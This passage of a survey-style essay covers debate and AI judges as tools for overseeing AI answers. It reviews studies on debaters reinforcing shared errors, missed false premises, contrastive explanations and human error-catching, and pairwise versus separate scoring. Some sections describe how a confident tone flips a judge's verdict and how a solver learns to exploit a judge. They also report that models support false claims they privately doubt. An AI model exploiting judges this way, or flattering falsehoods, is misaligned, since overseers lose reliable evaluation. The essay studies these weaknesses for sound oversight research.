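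Letting the systems cooperate removes the incentive to keep quiet, but discussion can spread mistakes. In many "multi-agent debate" experiments, models see one another's answers and may revise their own. In 65 of the 100 failed discussions that *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined, models reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up but the final step of combining answers missed it. According to *Remember and Reweight* (2026), shared misconceptions begin with a bias in what the models already believe, which peer influence then amplifies. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups of different models also often converged on wrong answers.

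An overseer could instead list the claims that neither debater disputes and ask about them separately. A fresh copy of the model, asked only which clock the log uses, would not be arguing for a diagnosis. This would reveal errors that a debater could identify but didn't mention, though not errors that no model can identify. Arguments rest on many undisputed claims, most of them true, so the overseer would need a way to choose which ones to check, such as the probe's confidence or how much both cases depend on the claim.

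### Questions with a false premise

When a question contains a false premise, both debaters receive it, however different they are. Noticing it is a separate skill. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) counts a response as a valid critique only if it identifies a specific flaw in the premises and explains it clearly. By this standard, pointing out that the monitor was faulty would count, but a general warning that the engineer's information may be unreliable would not.

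Models often miss flawed premises. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on recommendation requests that rested on such premises. On average, the models detected 52% of the flaws unprompted, and the best model detected 60%. When a model detected a problem, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly.

This is fairly encouraging for debate, provided that the rules reward a debater for rejecting the question. If two debaters each miss half of the flaws, both will miss 25% of the flaws when their misses are independent, and 35% when their misses have a correlation of 0.4.

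The choice of model can make a large difference here. BullshitBench v2, described by the model-testing site Arena, consists of 100 nonsensical questions written in real professional vocabulary. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the most, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Newer models have since replaced these. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, which would make them spend more effort on building an answer than on questioning the problem.

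The wording of a request also affects whether models challenge a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues presented each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. When given that demand, reasoning models left 37–70% of false claims unchallenged. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open-weight models had supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model's reasoning contained doubts about the claim. A debater assigned to argue that a network fault caused the outage is in a similar position to a model asked for a one-sided article, so assigning answers may make debaters less likely to question whether there was an outage at all.

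Simply telling models to look for false assumptions creates a different problem, because methods that catch more false assumptions also tend to reject more true ones (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*). With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false assumptions in a set of simple factual questions, but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

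Wang and colleagues estimate from a sample of 100 real user questions that about 13% rest on a false assumption. If 13 of 100 questions do, and each question makes one assumption, then at the rates for simple factual questions the model would object to 12 of those 13 and to 21 of the 87 sound questions. At the rates for questions about cancer, it would object to 60 of the 87 sound questions. The researchers found that, with a realistic mix of questions, answering without a special check gave the best results overall. A debate that rewards objections to the question would therefore need a judge who can distinguish a false assumption from one that a debater has merely failed to confirm.

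A debate between two answers to a mistaken question may still contain evidence that the question is mistaken. Suppose the website never went down. The defender of "network fault" points out that the database answered every query promptly, and the defender of "database overload" points out that the network lost no data. Both are right, so a judge can conclude that neither cause was at work. But a judge who must declare a winner can't act on that conclusion. Even a judge who may answer "neither" can't tell from the two refutations whether the website stayed up or went down for a reason both debaters missed, such as an expired certificate.

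The engineer could settle this by first holding a separate debate on whether the website went down. One side would then gain by finding records of visitors who loaded pages at 01:05. Neither side had a reason to look for these records while they argued about causes. This debate also needs careful wording, because if the question were whether the outage began before or after 01:00, both sides would again be assuming that there was an outage.

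## How a contrast changes what judges notice

A judge may notice a mistake that neither side mentions. In the outage debate, a judge who knew that the log runs on universal time could spot the misread timestamp. But few judges check everything, and comparing two answers may draw their attention elsewhere.

Experiments often measure how many questions people get right with an AI's help, which can hide how many of the AI's mistakes they catch. Someone who corrects 20 wrong answers but also rejects 20 right ones gets the same score as someone who accepts every answer, although only the first person helps an overseer find errors.

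### A second answer next to the first

Showing people a second answer can make them trust an AI's answer less. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues explained a model's top two answers, so the model itself supplied the alternative. In 2023, Si and colleagues had a language model check facts and showed people arguments for and against each claim, so the alternative was the opposite verdict. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) summarise both results in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Seeing two answers, or a second opinion from another AI or other people, made people rely less on wrong recommendations in some situations. Seeing arguments for and against a claim made them rely less on the model's wrong verdicts.

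Arguments for and against a claim always include one for the right verdict, but a model's top two answers may both be wrong. This could be why a second answer helped more in some situations than in others, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

### A likely human answer as the foil

In their own experiment, Buçinca and colleagues predicted which answer a person would probably give and explained why the AI's answer was better, rather than comparing the AI's answer with the model's runner-up. They mainly wanted to teach, because people who follow an AI's advice often don't get better at the task themselves. They thought an explanation would teach more if it addressed the mistake the reader was about to make.

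Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation covers the intensity of pilates, its benefits and its usual setting. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation leaves out intensity and setting, so a reader can't use it to judge whether pilates is gentle enough for Natalie.

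A kinesiology expert's rankings determined the correct answers, and a separate model trained on crowdworkers' choices predicted what people would say. The analysis covered 628 adults in the United States. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with one of five kinds of help, then another five alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Who or what chose the alternative | Right answers on the final five tasks | Wrong suggestions followed |
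|---|---|---|---|
| None | No alternative | 32% | No suggestions |
| One-sided explanation | No alternative | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | Chance | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | The participant | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | The model of human choices | 47% | 58% |

The final task scores are adjusted for how well participants did at the start. Participants who saw a contrast with a predicted answer learned clearly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. Their advantage over participants who saw random foils was less certain, perhaps because most of the seven exercises suit each character in some way, so even a random foil was worth considering.

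The contrasts did not make people better at using the AI while they had it. During the 14 tasks, people chose the right exercise 56% of the time with a predicted foil, 57% with their own answer as the foil and 58% with a one-sided explanation. No kind of contrast clearly changed how often they followed wrong suggestions.

The experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in catching errors, because of how the researchers produced them. To make the AI err, they had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and they used the second most likely wrong exercise as the foil. Both answers in the explanation were therefore wrong, and the explanation argued for the more tempting one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people compared two poor choices and settled for the better one. They leave open what would happen if the foil were better than the AI's answer.

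The 58% probably overstates the AI's influence, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. A better measure is how often people chose the right exercise on the tasks where the AI was wrong, which was 14% of the time for those who had its help and 29% for the group without it. Rejecting the AI's suggestion didn't guarantee a correct answer, because five of the seven exercises appeared in neither half of the contrast and only one of those was correct. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong in some other way.

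In this study, having people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's didn't make them less likely to follow bad advice, though it had in earlier studies. Buçinca and colleagues think the explanation was too persuasive because it told each participant why their own choice was worse. These participants also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw a contrast before choosing.

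A predicted human answer could still help an engineer find the misread timestamp if most engineers would suspect an expired certificate, but not if most would guess a network fault. An AI that learned from people may also share their mistakes, and then the predicted answer may be wrong for the same reason as the AI's.

### Catching errors without a foil

Recent studies of ordinary explanations provide a baseline for contrastive ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and error recovery separately. It counts an error as recovered only if the person rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks the right one. The study used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant saw ten questions, of which the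 AI answered six correctly.

The table shows some of the groups, which had 20 people each. Every group saw the AI's answer, and the second column lists anything shown with it.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
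| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, a language model's explanation helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, though they still missed more than half of the errors. On the visual puzzles, the group with explanations corrected the fewest errors, but the differences between groups were not statistically clear. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, which may have made different mistakes. The results may differ between tasks because a reader can check an argument against the wording of a logic question more easily than a verbal description against a pattern.

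Cohen and colleagues did not give anyone a foil, but the probabilities show the model's runner-up and how close it came. For the visual puzzles, they tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever the top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Overall accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of wrong answers corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. Accuracy rose only because the rule accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, so accuracy alone doesn't show that more errors got through.

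A smaller study by the same researchers separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their minds each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, while their confidence barely changed. The explanation then made them more confident, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

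With only two options, rejecting the wrong answer is enough to get the right one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used two-option tasks, so the alternative was always the one other option. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

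None of the explanations clearly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. About 30% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one outscored the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, though that difference could be due to chance. So people don't always choose the right answer even when it is the only alternative to the AI's wrong prediction, at least when the explanation argues only for that prediction. The for-and-against explanations of Si and colleagues used the same kind of alternative but included an argument for it.

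### What a contrast leaves out

A contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one because it omits reasons that favour both answers. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates this with a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent can get coffee from a shop, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a kitchen that requires a staff card. It fetches its own staff card.

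A full explanation of this action contains six reasons, one of which is the agent's belief that Ann is not in her office. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two reasons remain, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own. If Ann is actually in her office, anyone who has just seen her there can correct the false belief in the full explanation. The contrastive explanation omits that belief because Ann's whereabouts don't affect whose card to use. Asking why the agent didn't go to Ann's office would bring the belief back.

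When the questioner names no foil, Winikoff has the program work out every possible foil and keep each reason that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee example, this keeps the belief about Ann, but it makes the explanation longer. On 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. So a contrast with a single foil omits a larger share of the reasons when an action has more of them.

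Winikoff then tested explanations on 104 people, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. He chose the foils himself. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that was a reason to use either method. Winikoff thinks many readers hadn't expected the robot to toss the pancake and so found the comparison irrelevant.

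Contrastive explanations raised trust in both systems by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with full explanations. This was a good outcome because the systems deserved that trust. But the participants had no mistakes to catch, and an explanation that raises trust by leaving things out could also raise trust in a system that is wrong. In two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or complicated. A long list of reasons also gives readers more to object to, which would be useful if one of the reasons were false.

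One study he cites comes closer to testing whether people can find out what went wrong. Omeiza and colleagues showed people explanations of self-driving cars' actions. Those who saw contrastive explanations understood the cars no better than those who saw ordinary ones, but they were better at identifying who or what was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Counterfactual explanations compare the actual situation with a different one. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher credit score. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compares six styles of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan or making a medical diagnosis. Some styles used the opposite decision as the foil and compared the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with themselves at an earlier time, or with somebody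 else who got the opposite result. Other styles listed all the causes or described people who had received the same decision.

In Ahn and Alikhani's study, participants did not generally prefer the contrastive styles or find them easier to understand. Their ratings depended on the person, the kind of decision and the mental effort involved. The study measured people's impressions, not whether they could spot a wrong decision. A counterfactual could help them do that if it mentions the information that is wrong. An applicant who reads that a higher credit score would have changed the result can check whether the bank has her score right. If the bank has instead recorded the wrong income, she may never find out.

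Making a counterfactual easier to read may not make it more useful. Marusich and colleagues cite experiments by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn technical explanations into stories. In 90% of cases, people found the story more convincing than the bare counterfactual explanation. When the stories described which features had influenced a prediction, people understood the model much better, but they were no more or less likely to agree with it.

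In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, too, the benefit depended on the reader. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking (weighing new evidence and other people's views before deciding) got 52% of the final tasks right, while low scorers got 42%. How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to find out.

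### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

A language model acting as a judge can compare two answers side by side or score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that irrelevant features sway side-by-side comparisons much more often than separate scores. They took pairs of chatbot responses from an existing test set and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its content or correct its mistakes. The side-by-side verdict switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, while the order of the separate scores changed in only 9%.

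A second test used requests with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, so a program could check which responses complied. Side-by-side comparison and separate scoring both usually favoured a response that followed all the rules over one that broke some. When the researchers made the rule-breaking response more assertive, side-by-side comparison became much less accurate, especially if the response broke only one or two rules, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

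*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tests one judge, an early version of GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of responses. The judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100 and also compared the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve over choosing at random, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference ratings favoured one response. When the judge compared those responses directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choice was right 78.5% of the time.

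Both findings can hold because a direct comparison magnifies any remaining difference between two answers, whether in quality or in tone. Suppose a judge's impression is 7.2 points for answer A and 6.9 for answer B. If the judge scores each answer in whole points, both get 7, and the overseer has to choose at random. A direct comparison correctly favours A. Now suppose someone rewrites B in a more confident tone, which adds 0.4 points to the judge's impression. Both answers still score 7, but B wins the direct comparison because of its tone.

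It therefore matters why two answers with equal scores differ. Tripathi and colleagues studied cases in which tone was the only new difference, so any change of verdict was a mistake. In the later study, many tied pairs differed in quality according to the reference ratings, so a judge that picked a winner did better than chance. But those ratings only approximate quality, and if they are also higher for answers with a confident tone, some of the apparent improvement may come from style.

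Coarse scores can't be the whole explanation, because separate scoring still detected broken formatting rules. Tripathi and colleagues argue that putting two responses together makes small differences in tone more prominent, since the judge can compare the responses with each other as well as with the request. They used older models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and a stronger judge may be harder to distract.

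The difference between comparing responses and scoring them separately matters most in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever wins. Tripathi and colleagues showed what this might look like by rewriting the responses of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive tone. Those models rose sharply in the ranking when judges compared responses side by side, and moved less when judges scored each response separately. Similarly, in a preliminary result from Kenton and colleagues, a solver learned to exploit a judge more quickly when the judge compared solutions than when it saw only one.

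Comparing candidates can give worse results than scoring them separately, even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge. This happened with both GPT-5 and a smaller model in a test that compared every pair of four candidates and counted the text each method used. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* therefore recommends testing a judge on the exact kind of choice it will make.

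Separate scores also contain information that a comparison discards. If two diagnoses of the outage both score 2 out of 7, the overseer knows that neither is good. If the judge only compares them, one wins, and the verdict doesn't show that the winner is bad. An overseer could score the answers first, reject those that score too low, and compare only the ones that tie. The scores would still show when every answer is bad, and the comparison would pick up small differences between tied answers, but the judge could still choose between them based on a confident tone.

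Language models can also change their ranking of two answers because of a third. In a separate experiment, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses at once, then replaced the third response and checked whether the first two changed places. The order reversed in 10.5% of cases with the smaller model and 7.1% with the larger. When the replaced response came first in the list instead of last, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, since the third response may contain a fact that casts doubt on one of the others. If an answer mentions the universal-time clock, for instance, a judge has good reason to reconsider the others. But the effect of position suggests that much of the instability has nothing to do with content.

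The same models also showed the kind of circular preferences that can let an opponent beat any answer, in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger.

### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

A contrast may also have less effect on a judge who already holds a view. Carro and colleagues asked judges which of two prepared statements was true, showed them a debate and asked again. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

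The difference between the statements could bring a judge's mistaken belief into the debate. A judge might believe, for example, that supersonic aircraft never existed. One statement about American policy in the 1970s says that the government restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other says that it only funded exploratory research. Each debater had to argue in line with one general belief, so they disputed whether supersonic aircraft existed as well as what the policy was. In the outage debate, however, nobody would challenge a judge's mistaken belief about the clock.

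Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate result is encouraging, but part of the rise may be luck, because the judges in that group began below the 50% expected from guessing and some of them would probably have done better on a second try anyway.

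The researchers also checked whether people had changed their general belief or only their view of one statement. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the group that answered the original question. With this number of judges, however, 58.4% is not clearly better than guessing.

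People's confidence after a debate was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Of everyone who read the relevant debate, 61.3% chose the true statement. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% did. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and review the others. Combining several people's verdicts by vote gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

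Model judges were less consistent. The researchers instructed each model to hold either a sound or a mistaken general belief. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 held. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a sound belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a mistaken one, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Consultancy weakened the belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when it was sound and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was mistaken. A debate always includes a case for what the judge already believes, which may make that belief easier to keep. A consultant argues for only one statement, which was false in half of the sessions.

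Other models responded differently. With a mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Even after improving, Gemini rejected the true statement about four times out of five. These models were following an instruction, and a model that has made an honest mistake may be easier to correct.

Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

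When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the judge in the minority tended to give in whether or not it was right. A lone judge who was right abandoned the true statement 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge who was wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. Making the group agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of different models, lone judges who were wrong gave in more often than those who were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed groups of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve the accuracy of groups of seven copies of the same model.
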